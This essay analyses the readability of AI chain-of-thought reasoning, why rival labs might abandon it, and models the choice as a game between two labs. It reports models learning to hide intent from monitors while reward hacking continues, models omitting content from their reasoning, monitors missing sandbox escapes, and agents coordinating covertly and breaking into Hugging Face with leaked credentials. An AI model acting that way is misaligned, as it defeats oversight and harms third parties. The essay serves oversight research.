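# Keeping AI reasoning readable across rival labs as a collective action problem

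## What readable AI reasoning is and how it can be lost

A reasoning model is an AI language model that writes out intermediate steps as text, called its chain of thought (CoT), before it answers a question or takes an action. Most leading AI models of 2026 work this way, and their developers check the text, usually with other AI models, for signs of deception, cheating or attempts to get round security controls. They can do this because of how they currently build and train the models. Several changes that would make a model cheaper or more capable would also make its reasoning harder to read, so a developer may give up a safeguard that it and its rivals all value.

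Researchers first obtained chains of thought by asking ordinary chatbots to think step by step, which improved the answers. This text was of limited use to an overseer because, as *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains, developers train chatbots to make everything they write look helpful and harmless, including this reasoning. Developers train reasoning models differently, using reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts many tasks and receives a reward for good results. In the simplest version, the reward depends only on the final answer, so the reasoning text matters only if it helps the model reach that answer. The text can therefore contain things that training would penalise in an answer, such as a plan to cheat.

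A monitor is a person or, usually, another AI model that reads a model's reasoning and actions to detect misbehaviour. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes it as typical practice to use one frontier AI agent to watch another. When the monitor flags something, the developer can block the action, substitute a safer one or send the case to a human reviewer. The system in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) uses probes on the model's internal activity, then a reviewing model, then automated investigators and finally human staff.

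Reading a model's chain of thought (CoT) helps monitors because models often state their plans outright, in phrases as blunt as "Let's hack". OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compared monitors across 24 test environments. In almost every setting, monitors that could read the CoT did substantially better than those that saw only actions and final outputs. Models that reasoned for longer also tended to be easier to monitor.

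### Why long reasoning passes through text

Nearly all frontier models use an architecture called the transformer, which is a stack of layers. Text enters at the bottom as tokens (words or pieces of words) in numerical form. Each layer performs calculations on what the layers below it produced, and the top layer's output is used to produce the next token. One trip up the stack is called a pass. Because the number of layers is fixed, the number of calculations a model can do in sequence during a pass is limited. Wider layers only increase how many calculations it can do at the same time.

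A calculation might start with 7 and have six steps: double it, add 5, multiply by 3, subtract 9, halve the result and add 8. Each step needs the previous result, so parallel work cannot shorten the chain. A toy transformer with three layers, each able to do one step, would reach 14, 19 and then 57 in a single pass, which is roughly equivalent to doing the sum in one's head. It would have no layers left for the other three steps. If it can write, it puts down "57" at the end of the first pass. The next pass reads that number in at the first layer and continues to 48, 24 and 32. Real layers can do far more than one arithmetic step each, but they also limit how many sequential steps a model can do in one pass.

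Serial depth is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step depends on the one before. The whole sum has a serial depth of six. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through something interpretable, such as text. For the toy model, it is three. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares the written tokens to a scratchpad on which the model leaves notes to itself.

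The model can keep the 57 in its internal numbers and look back at it when processing later tokens. But each layer can draw only on the layers below it, so a result retrieved this way keeps moving up the stack. The model can return a result to the bottom layer only by writing it as a token.

Korbak and colleagues argue that for sufficiently difficult tasks, a transformer has to use its chain of thought as working memory, and that by default people can understand what it writes there. They call this the externalized reasoning property. The architecture guarantees only that some of the reasoning passes through tokens. People can understand those tokens because models pick up the habit of writing intelligibly from the vast amount of human writing in their early training. A model could in principle give its tokens private meanings, or write down the innocent part of its reasoning and do the incriminating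 part internally.

Models also write out a good deal of reasoning that they could have done without text. Monitoring this reasoning still catches misbehaviour, but it is less robust than monitoring tasks that a model can do only by writing out its reasoning, and the number of such tasks is shrinking. AISI gave models maths problems and did not let them write any working. According to a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best model AISI had tested before solved problems that would take the student about six minutes.

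### Monitorability, faithfulness and visibility

Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect properties of interest, such as deception, from a model's reasoning text. OpenAI stresses that it depends on both the monitor and the model, so it rises when the monitor is more capable and falls when the model's text is harder to follow. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) uses the word more broadly, to include what an overseer can tell from actions, outputs and other evidence.

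Faithfulness, a stricter standard, is the degree to which the written reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer. Several research groups have found that chains of thought leave things out, but a monitor can often work with an incomplete text. If a coding agent writes that it will skip the failing tests but omits how it chose which ones to skip, its account is not fully faithful, yet any monitor would catch the plan to skip tests. A monitor could not read a complete record written in a private code, however faithful it was.

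Monitorability does not require that the public can see the reasoning text. A developer can show customers a summary, or nothing at all, and still run its monitors on the full reasoning. Korbak and colleagues declined to recommend publication. They reasoned that users who saw the text could report problems, but the developer would then come under pressure to make it "look safe" for legal and reputational reasons, and training it to look safe could ruin its value as evidence. However, hiding the reasoning also prevents outsiders from testing it. When OpenAI compared its own models with those of other developers in 2025, it used outside models that gave access to the full chain of thought, including Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Kimi K2 Thinking.

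### Four routes by which developers can lose it

A developer puts direct optimisation pressure on the CoT when the training reward depends on the reasoning text itself. The aim may be harmless, such as shortening the text or keeping out offensive content. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes the classic example of how this can go wrong. OpenAI lowered agents' reward during training whenever their reasoning set off the CoT monitor. Most of the misbehaviour continued, but the agents learned to hide their intent, so a developer relying on the monitor's alerts would have thought the problem largely solved.

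Indirect pressure arises even if nobody grades the reasoning. The same internal parameters usually produce both the CoT and the final answer, so training that makes answers look good can also change the CoT. Human raters who see the reasoning may let it influence their scores. Careful developers may also add pressure if they use a monitor to find cheating in training and then fix the tasks that allowed it. Over many training runs, the cheating that survives may be the kind the monitor misses. Korbak and colleagues list as an open question how much direct or indirect pressure a CoT can withstand.

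The text can also drift away from readable language without any pressure on how it looks. In older training methods, people wrote or judged nearly all the data, which kept the language human. RL that rewards only correct answers does nothing to keep it human, and a large amount of it might push a model towards shorthand or something stranger. The evidence so far is mixed. OpenAI tracked monitorability over two of its frontier RL runs in 2025 and found no material decline, though it warned that two runs are few and that much larger ones could behave differently. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that RL and training on model-generated data can raise CoT controllability, which is a model's ability to change what its reasoning text shows when asked or motivated to. The text can remain grammatical while this happens. In the AISI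 tests that 凤凰网 describes, recent models were better than older ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but struggled to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figure for how often this occurs in ordinary use.

Latent reasoning, also called neuralese, takes place in a model's internal numerical states and never appears as text. Some new architectures deliberately allow it. For example, recurrent depth (or the looped transformer) passes data through the same layers several times before the model writes anything. In the toy example, a second pass through the three layers would finish the sum without any written steps.

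Developers can also lose some monitorability simply by building better models. OpenAI found that models that predict text better after their initial training (those with lower perplexity) also reason better without a CoT. A rule that forbade only particular architectures or training methods would not prevent this loss. OpenAI concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their CoT as they grow more intelligent, though it called its two measures, reasoning without a CoT and controllability, imperfect proxies. AISI researchers Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report a similar trend in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*. In tests of models before release, they found that many of the properties that monitoring relies on were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

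### The position paper of July 2025

Much of this analysis was already in the paper that Korbak and colleagues posted on 15 July 2025 and revised that December. Its 41 authors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and researchers from AISI and from independent safety organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research. Four more people endorsed it: Samuel Bowman of Anthropic, the Turing laureate Geoffrey Hinton, John Schulman of Thinking Machines and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. It is unusual for people from so many rival companies to sign the same paper, but they all signed as individuals, and the paper commits no company to anything. None of the authors or endorsers listed a Chinese developer as their affiliation.

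"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" asks frontier developers to create good evaluations of monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the documents that accompany a new model), and consider the scores when deciding what to train and release. It does not call for any bans. A developer considering an architecture without a monitorable chain of thought might weigh whether to go ahead, and explain its decision in the system card if it releases the model. If monitorability falls during training, the developer might return to an earlier version of the model. But if supervising the reasoning process greatly improved a model's behaviour and reduced monitorability only slightly, the developer might accept the reduction.

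They acknowledged that when a task does not require written reasoning, a clean CoT is weak evidence of safety, because the harmful reasoning could have happened internally. They added that some dangerous actions may need little reasoning, and that future models that understand their situation may learn to obscure what they write. They also worried that a firm commitment to protect the CoT in its present form could rule out better safety methods, and they recommended monitoring only as an addition to other research. One of them, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, has since become a central figure in the dispute over Astra (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*). He told reporters in September 2026 that the thoughts of AI models would keep getting harder to monitor (Mills, 2026, *AI models are becoming unknowable*).

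### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills on an evaluation called ExploitGym, with some safeguards switched off, and had not meant them to reach the internet. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible, though agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

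According to OpenAI's technical report, from May onwards agents in separate training runs left one another notes in an internal service for downloading software packages, which they came to use as a message board. On 8 July they found a way through that service to the internet. Two days later one agent found 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials and posted them on the board for the others. Between 11 and 13 July agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and obtained credentials for its internal systems. They were mostly looking for the answers to their test. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July.

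The agents' reasoning was terse but readable. In one passage from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent wrote that it was attacking a third party with a leaked token, "potentially outside intended scope", and that this was "arguably unauthorized". OpenAI already had chain-of-thought monitors on many of its training runs and on most internal use of its coding agents, but not on these evaluations. OpenAI says its later system would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach.

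That claim deserves some caution because it comes from the company responsible and concerns a monitoring system that OpenAI had expanded after the event. OpenAI also refined its monitor for the investigation with the benefit of hindsight. An alert also has to lead to action. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a conventional security tool picked up suspicious activity on 27 June, but the staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that CoT monitoring offers little practical protection, since detecting trouble in a single transcript does not mean a developer can raise a usable alarm across millions. His objection counts against any developer that treats the monitor as sufficient, but it does not show that the developer would be as well off without the reasoning text,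 which OpenAI also used afterwards to work out why the agents had behaved as they did.

Without readable reasoning, a monitor has to rely largely on a model's actions, and AISI's results suggest that this is getting harder. 凤凰网 reports that in the least protected of AISI's simulated sandboxes, a monitor that saw only actions missed 45% of the escapes Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 attempted, compared with under 15% for earlier models.

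The model succeeded without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out. This figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, and it comes from a pre-release version with safeguards off.

### Why one developer's choice affects the others

OpenAI decided which of its evaluations to monitor, but the agents broke into other companies' systems. They got into Hugging Face, a customer environment at the cloud company Modal Labs, and an account on another service, while OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data. A developer that lets its models' reasoning become unreadable would similarly put outsiders at risk, and those outsiders would have no say in the decision and probably wouldn't know about it.

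The choice also affects rival developers. Keeping reasoning readable can require a developer to give up some capability, speed or money, a sacrifice known as the monitorability tax. OpenAI gives the example of running a smaller model that reasons at length instead of a large one that reasons briefly. The smaller model is easier to monitor and nearly as capable, but it uses more computing power. If one company stops making this sacrifice, it can offer a better or cheaper product, and companies that still make it have to explain the difference to customers who may never see a chain of thought. Hashim reports that some researchers have long expected competition to push companies away from readable reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, shares this concern, and its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) warns that technical and commercial pressures could end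 this visibility into AI reasoning. A developer that resists these pressures bears the whole burden itself, while much of the protection goes to companies like Hugging Face.

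## What a developer gains by giving up readable reasoning

The size of that burden depends on how much a developer would gain by letting more of its models' reasoning happen outside the text. In 2024 and 2025 researchers built models that reasoned partly in internal numbers, but these were small, and either awkward to train or slow to run. A design from 2026 removes most of those drawbacks. Developers can also gain by training the reasoning text to look better or by shortening it. Ordinary improvements in pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, also reduce how much of its reasoning a model needs to write down.

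### Continuous thoughts

At the end of each pass, a transformer's top layer holds a long list of numbers, called its hidden state, but only the written token returns to the bottom layer. A token chosen from 100,000 options conveys at most about 17 bits of information (log₂ 100,000), while the hidden state can hold far more.

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduces Coconut, a method that lets a model reason without producing a token at each step. The model reads the question normally, then a special marker switches it into a latent mode. The hidden state from the end of each pass, called a "continuous thought", now goes directly into the first layer for the next pass. After a set number of these thoughts, another marker switches the model back to language so that it can write the answer. A toy model that had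 reached 57 partway through a sum could send that number back to its first layer and finish the sum without writing anything.

A model has to learn to reason in continuous thoughts. Hao and colleagues first trained a model on worked solutions in ordinary language. They then replaced the first written step of each solution with continuous thoughts, later the first two steps, and so on. The training score counted only the remaining text, so the model was not rewarded for making a continuous thought resemble the sentence it replaced. An overseer therefore cannot assume that these thoughts are sentences in another form.

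Hao and colleagues tested GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, on logic puzzles. Each puzzle states how a set of concepts relate, and the model has to find a path of up to six steps through them. Models trained on written reasoning often invented links or ended at the wrong concept. Coconut's accuracy rose as continuous thoughts replaced more of the written steps. Their explanation is that a written step commits the model to one path, while a continuous thought lets it keep several possible next steps open and drop the bad ones later. On school maths problems, they reported only that continuous thoughts helped, much as written steps do.

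The method took a lot of computation to train. A transformer normally trains on every position in a text at once, because the whole text is available in advance. Continuous thoughts do not exist until the model computes them, so a solution with six of them needs seven passes, one after another. Training also relied on written solutions.

### Recurrent depth

Geiping and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, put the extra computation inside the step that produces each token. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) describes how a model of this general kind works. An input stage turns the problem into an internal state. A core block of layers then refines that state repeatedly, using the same parameters each time, for as many loops as the operator chooses. An output stage turns the final state into an answer. Extra loops add no parameters or text. If the three-layer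 toy model looped 50 times, its opaque serial depth would rise from 3 to 150.

Geiping and colleagues trained one such model at scale. According to *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), it had 3.5 billion parameters, was trained on 800 billion tokens and could run up to 50 loops, at which point it used as much computation as a 50-billion-parameter model. Geiping and colleagues reported that the additional loops greatly improved results on reasoning tasks without special training data, though they called the model a proof of concept.

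Looping saves tokens but takes extra time and memory. *LoopCoder-v2* explains that every loop is another full run through the shared block, so the delay before each token grows in proportion to the number of loops. Standard software also stores the block's intermediate results separately for each loop. A developer that loops the block four times therefore needs roughly four times the memory for those results, and benefits overall only if the model then writes much less or answers much better.

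### Latent feedback in 2026

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, found a way to send the hidden state back at almost no running cost. Their model still writes a token after every pass, but it also keeps the hidden state and feeds the two into the bottom layer together. If *e* is the token in numerical form and *h* is the hidden state, the next input is:

(W₁ × *h*) ⊙ σ(W₂ × *e*)

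W₁ and W₂ are grids of numbers learned in training, σ maps each value to between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The hidden state supplies the content, and the token scales each part of it. This model could pass on the 57 while writing an unrelated word.

Wang and colleagues note that latent feedback does not increase the total number of steps a model can do in sequence. A three-layer model that writes 100 tokens can do about 300 steps with or without it. But a standard model can do at most three of those steps in a row without passing through text that an overseer can read, whereas a model with latent feedback can do all 300. Latent feedback therefore leaves total serial depth unchanged but causes a hundredfold increase in opaque serial depth, the number of steps a model can do in a row without passing through text.

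Wang and colleagues also kept most of the speed of normal training. The model first processes a text in the ordinary way, at all positions at once. It then shifts every hidden state one position along, combines it with the token there and processes the whole text again in the same parallel way. Each extra pass uses more computing power, so for the larger runs they used the standard method for the first three-quarters of training and added extra passes only after that. A developer could therefore convert a partly trained model. When they used at most two passes, the feedback became unstable once it ran for longer than it had in training. Using three passes for 3% of the training batches fixed this.

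The table gives percentage scores for models with one billion parameters after training to follow instructions. The model with latent feedback used 50% more computation in pretraining than the standard model beside it and processed each prompt twice.

| Test | Standard, 400 billion tokens | Latent feedback, 400 billion tokens | Standard, 1 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 68.4 | 73.1 | 70.1 |
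| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 46.4 | 48.8 | 47.4 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 44.9 | 48.8 | 50.0 |
| MBPP (coding) | 40.3 | 42.3 | 41.9 |

The feedback model beat the trillion-token model on three of the four tests while using about 60% as much pretraining computation. Some of the margins are thin, such as the lead of seven problems out of 500 on MATH-500. The trillion-token model also trained with a different batch size, which may have affected its scores. Wang and colleagues summarize the gain more cautiously, as equivalent to training on roughly 1.5 times as many tokens. The extra passes increase pretraining computation by 28% to 50%, which offsets much of that benefit.

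The gain when the model is in use is easier to isolate, because Wang and colleagues could run the same trained model with the feedback on or off. Switching it on raised the 400-billion-token model's scores by 0.7 to 3.6 points on the four tests and added less than 1% to the work of producing each token. The improvement is modest, but a developer that did without the feedback would lose it on every request.

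Before instruction training, the model also tended to reason more briefly when feedback was on, but the effect weakened afterwards. Wang and colleagues suspect this was because ordinary models had written the worked examples, which taught the new model to write out every step. They have not tried training the model on its own attempts, which might keep its reasoning short. Reinforcement learning normally trains models this way, so a frontier developer that adopted latent feedback might see its models' reasoning shrink more than these experiments suggest.

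All of this comes from models far smaller than any frontier system. The leading developers publish little about their architectures, although the press has reported that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer. At least three other projects published similar feedback designs at about the same time. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) warns that such designs could quickly make reasoning much harder to monitor, and that letting AI agents send each other internal states instead of messages could do the same.

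The length of a model's written reasoning may not reveal a loss of monitorability. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) compared two looped models from the Ouro family at different numbers of loops on eight tasks. On most tasks, the number of loops made little difference to how much the models wrote. Between four and eight loops, changes in length did not correlate significantly with changes in monitorability. A developer that watched only for shorter transcripts could miss reasoning shifting into the loops.

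### Training the text to look better

A developer can also be tempted to grade the reasoning itself. Lowering a model's reward when it writes that it intends to cheat looks like a direct way to stop the cheating, and it reduces the number of alerts. Safety can also be a motive. The Frontier Model Forum points to process supervision, which rewards a model for good steps as well as good results. This may improve safety, but it may also require training the chain of thought. The Forum accepts that future research could favour process supervision even if monitorability suffers.

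In OpenAI's 2025 experiment, most of the misbehaviour continued after the agents had learned to hide their intent. Google has since published figures for a similar effect in the safety card for its Gemini 4 Argon model, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). Google examined a small training run, separate from any production model, that had put pressure on the model's thoughts. It looked for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in a task to collect the reward without doing what the developer wanted.

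Over the run, features of solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common, while words related to hacking became 61% less common in the reasoning. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without visible thoughts, the model kept mentioning its hacks at about the same rate, which Google takes as evidence that the pressure on the thoughts caused the change.

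With figures like these, a developer could misread its own results. Suppose the model hacks 100 tasks at the start and the number of hacks rises by the same 26%. A monitor that relied on the model admitting its hacks would catch about 89 of the 100 at first and about 80 of the 126 at the end. The developer would see alerts fall by a tenth while the cheating grew by a quarter. Google's run was small, so the rates may not carry over to a large model. The direction agrees with OpenAI's result, and in both cases the developer mainly gained a better-looking transcript.

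### Shorter reasoning and the monitorability tax

Each token of reasoning requires another pass through the model. The developer pays for the computation and the customer waits for it, so both have reason to prefer a model that reaches the same answer in fewer tokens. But brief reasoning tends to be harder to monitor, and OpenAI noted in its December 2025 study that limits on time or tokens give a model an incentive to reason less. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) treat compression as a recognised way to damage a chain of thought, and they used it to produce one of their deliberately degraded test models.

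OpenAI tried to measure how much a developer would lose by resisting this. It trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied about a hundredfold, gave them all reinforcement learning on the same maths, science and coding tasks, and ran each at several levels of reasoning effort. It could then compare how easy the models were to monitor at the same level of capability.

It measured monitorability with a score called g-mean². In its usual form, this multiplies the share of true cases a monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears none of the honest work.

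OpenAI found that a developer could generally make monitoring easier by replacing a large model at low effort with a smaller one at higher effort, though this takes more computation. Suppose a large model uses ten units of computation per token and solves 70% of a set of problems with 1,000 tokens each, or 10,000 units per problem. A smaller model uses two units per token and needs 8,000 tokens per problem to solve 69%, or 16,000 units per problem. Choosing the smaller model takes 60% more computation and lowers accuracy by one percentage point.

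But a rival could use the same 16,000 units to run the large model for 1,600 tokens and perhaps solve 73%, four points more than the developer. OpenAI calls both the additional computation and the lost capability a "monitorability tax". The comparison with the rival is less favorable to the developer, and it is the one that matters in a competitive market.

OpenAI judged the loss of capability to be small, but it trained each model only once, and its medium-sized model didn't fit the pattern of the others. It tested capability on tasks similar to the training tasks. It also left out waiting time, which could matter a great deal to a customer because the small model in the example has to write eight times as many tokens, although it produces each one faster. Latent feedback would add to the tax, since a developer that insisted on ordinary text would give up an improvement that takes almost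 no extra compute to run.

A developer may be able to keep a model easy to monitor without slowing down all of its work. OpenAI asked models follow-up questions after they had answered, such as whether they had done something "sketchy", and gave a monitor the new reasoning. This made the models easier to monitor, especially those that had reasoned briefly at first. The questions helped less when the monitor saw only the model's reply and not the reasoning behind it. A developer could ask follow-up questions only in suspicious cases and let the model work quickly on everything else, but the results are preliminary, and the method still needs follow-up reasoning that a monitor can read.

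### Losing it without deciding to

Some of the loss comes from the most basic way of improving a language model. In pretraining, the model is given a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Perplexity measures how well it predicts the text. It is *e* raised to the average of −ln *p* over the whole text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

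Pretraining works by lowering a model's perplexity, so every developer that pretrains is trying to lower it. This matters because OpenAI found in November 2026 that models with lower perplexity reason better without a chain of thought. The pseudonymous researcher draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathered further evidence of this relationship and asked all frontier developers to publish it for their own models, as OpenAI has done. The evidence is a strong correlation with a plausible mechanism. OpenAI had pointed out in 2025 that a larger model does more computation for each token it writes, which leaves more room for reasoning that it doesn't write down.

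A developer can therefore lose monitorability even when every team does its job well. The pretraining team lowers perplexity because that makes the model better at almost everything. The product team cuts the number of tokens because customers dislike waiting. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds that a reward that fails to capture what the developer wants can make the reasoning harder to monitor, and it lists accidental grading of the reasoning among the other causes. If the developer compares each model only with the one before, it might accept a series of small losses that it would have refused all at once.

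Some evidence counts against the idea that every gain in capability makes reasoning harder to read. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) tracked small models through reinforcement learning and found only a weak and inconsistent link between capability and monitorability. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, monitorability in maths rose with performance in maths, but the relationship was often negative in other subjects. In a four-billion-parameter model, it was negative for maths and positive for code. The study covered only one stage of training in small models, so monitorability may still decline across generations of larger ones.

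OpenAI's findings on controllability, a model's ability to control what its reasoning shows, are hard to reconcile. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI reported that controllability was somewhat higher in larger models but fell quickly with more post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning. In November, it reported that reinforcement learning could raise controllability. The effect may depend on the kind of training, in which case a developer cannot assume that a new training method will affect controllability as the last one did.

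A developer may also be able to repair some of the damage. Bakker, Anwar and two colleagues added a training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. They measured this as mutual information, which is how much reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output. This training uses no monitor, so the model does not learn to evade one. They tested it on models whose reasoning they had degraded by compressing it, by training against a monitor or by training on synthetic documents, and the reasoning became easier to monitor in all three cases. The training also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose reasoning had not been degraded.

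The method puts optimisation pressure on the CoT, though the pressure is meant to make it more useful. It also requires a developer to add a training stage for oversight, which is a form of monitorability tax. A company would first have to notice the loss and decide it was worth repairing.

### What readable reasoning gives its developer

Developers have selfish reasons to keep reasoning readable. When a model hacks its reward in training, the developer ends up with a product that games tests instead of doing what customers want. If the hack appears in the model's reasoning, the developer can see which task to fix. In Google's small run, a developer could initially have found almost nine in ten of the hacks by reading the reasoning.

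Reasoning text also helps a developer judge its own tests. OpenAI says one benefit of the chain of thought is that it can show whether a model detects that it is being evaluated and behaves differently as a result. If it does, the developer's safety scores may be worthless, and so may any release decision based on them. After a failure, the text helps the developer work out what went wrong, as it did when OpenAI investigated the Hugging Face breach.

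Readable reasoning also makes spending on monitoring more effective. When OpenAI had monitors do more reasoning about a model's behaviour, those given its chain of thought improved faster than those given only its actions and answer. A developer that gave up readable reasoning might have to pay for more monitoring and still get a worse result, offsetting part of what it saved by shortening the reasoning.

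Keeping reasoning in text also has an engineering benefit. In an ordinary transformer, a developer can rebuild the model's working state from the text alone, for example when a customer returns to an old conversation. With latent feedback, the text isn't enough, because each step also depended on a hidden state that nobody stored. Wang and colleagues found that three passes over the text recovered a close approximation of that state, with the model choosing the same next token 99.88% of the time, but they tested this on only four solutions averaging 420 tokens.

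Reinforcement learning raises a related problem. Developers often train a model on attempts that a slightly different version of it produced, which requires calculating how likely the current version would have been to write the same tokens. An ordinary transformer can do this in a single parallel pass, but a model with latent feedback has to replay the attempt one token at a time to get an exact answer. Wang and colleagues suggest shortcuts but have not tested them. Because reinforcement learning is central to making reasoning models, this problem may deter developers more than the loss of oversight does, until someone finds a shortcut that works.

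## The incentives of rival labs, modelled as a game

Whether a developer gives up readable reasoning depends partly on what it expects its rivals to do. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, can model this decision. Nobody has measured the quantities in the model below, so its numbers only illustrate how changing one of them changes the result.

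### Two labs and four possible games

Two labs each decide whether to keep their models' reasoning readable or to abandon it. Four quantities matter:

- *v* is what readable reasoning is worth to the lab that has it, for instance in finding reward hacks and diagnosing failures.
- *g* is the competitive gain to a lab that abandons it while its rival keeps it.
- *c* is what the rival then loses, mainly in customers.
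- *h* is the harm that each abandonment does to both labs, for instance by making a serious accident more likely.

If both labs keep readable reasoning, each gets *v*. If one abandons it, that lab gets *g* − *h* and the other gets *v* − *c* − *h*. If both abandon it, each gets −2*h*, because neither gets *v* or an edge over the other, and each abandonment lowers both labs' payoffs by *h*. The table gives Lab A's payoff first.

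| | Lab B keeps | Lab B abandons |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A keeps | *v*, *v* | *v* − *c* − *h*, *g* − *h* |
| Lab A abandons | *g* − *h*, *v* − *c* − *h* | −2*h*, −2*h* |

Lab A can work out its best reply to each of Lab B's choices. If B keeps, A does better by abandoning when *g* − *h* is more than *v*, which means *g* > *v* + *h*. If B abandons, A does better by abandoning too when −2*h* is more than *v* − *c* − *h*, which means *c* > *v* + *h*. Both comparisons use *v* + *h* because a lab that abandons loses its own use of the reasoning and bears its share of the harm it causes. Since *g* and *c* can each be above or below *v* + *h*, there are four cases.

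| | *c* above *v* + *h* | *c* below *v* + *h* |
|---|---|---|
| *g* above *v* + *h* | Prisoner's dilemma: both abandon | One abandons and the other keeps |
| *g* below *v* + *h* | Assurance game: both keep or both abandon | Both keep |

Let *v* = 2, *h* = 1 and *c* = 4, so that *v* + *h* = 3. If *g* = 5, a lab that abandons readable reasoning while its rival keeps it gets 4 instead of 2. A lab that keeps it while its rival abandons it gets −3, instead of the −2 it would get by abandoning it too. Each lab therefore abandons readable reasoning whatever the other does, and both get −2 instead of the 2 they would get if both kept it. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promises alone do not solve it, because each lab would gain by breaking its promise even if it were certain the other would keep its own.

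If *g* is only 2.5, a lab that is alone in abandoning readable reasoning gets 1.5, so neither wants to go first. But each would still follow the other, since following gives it −2 and holding out gives it −3. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. It has two stable outcomes, and the labs could get stuck in the worse one even though both prefer the other.

The mixed case arises only when *g* is large and *c* is small. With *g* = 5 and *c* = 2, the lab that abandons readable reasoning gets 4 and the lab that keeps it gets −1, which is better than the −2 it would get by abandoning it too. A lab might be in the second position if most of its customers were banks or hospitals that insisted on readable reasoning. If *g* and *c* are both below 3, both labs keep their reasoning readable without any agreement.

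### How far a lab has to trust its rival

In the assurance game, a lab's best choice depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to keep. If Lab A puts this probability at *p*, it does best to keep when

*p* ≥ (*c* − *v* − *h*) / (*c* − *g*)

With *c* = 4 and *g* = 2.5, the threshold is 1 / 1.5, so A should keep its reasoning readable only if it is at least two-thirds sure that B will do the same. The threshold rises to 91% if *g* is 2.9 and falls to 33% if *g* is 1.

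Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, used a general version of this calculation in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) to study whether AI companies would invest enough in safety. They identified five factors that make cooperation more likely, each with a counterpart here: more trust (*p*), a larger shared gain from cooperating (*v*), a smaller loss from cooperating when the other company doesn't (*c*), a smaller advantage from cheating (*g*) and a larger shared loss if everyone cheats (*h*). They point out that trust and incentives reinforce each other. If *g* falls, A becomes more willing to keep, which gives B more reason to trust A. Distrust can build up in the same way.

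A false rumour can therefore lead a lab to abandon readable reasoning. After the press reported that GPT-6 Astra was a looped transformer, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he wanted to avoid a race towards unmonitorability caused by confused reporting, according to an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (*万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*). In the assurance game above, a report that lowered a lab's trust in its rival from 80% to 60% would be enough to make it abandon readable reasoning. In a prisoner's dilemma the report would change nothing, because every lab would do so anyway.

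### Repeated choices and slow detection

Labs make this choice again with every new model, so a lab thinking of abandoning the norm has to consider how its rival will respond later. Suppose both labs start by keeping the norm and one then defects, meaning it abandons the norm for private gain while the other still keeps it. The other lab finds out after *L* months and abandons the norm for good. Let *d* be the weight a lab gives to next month's payoff relative to this month's. A *d* of 0.9 could mean that the lab values each month's payoff 10% less than the previous month's, or that it sees a 10% chance each month that the race will end.

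The defector gets *g* − *h* for *L* months and −2*h* in every month after that. It would have had *v* throughout by keeping. The threat of retaliation is enough to deter it if

(1 − *d*^*L*)(*g* − *h* − *v*) ≤ *d*^*L*(*v* + 2*h*)

The left side is the extra profit before the rival reacts, and the right side is the loss afterwards. The weights, 1 − *d*^*L* and *d*^*L*, add up to one and represent how much the lab cares about each stretch of time.

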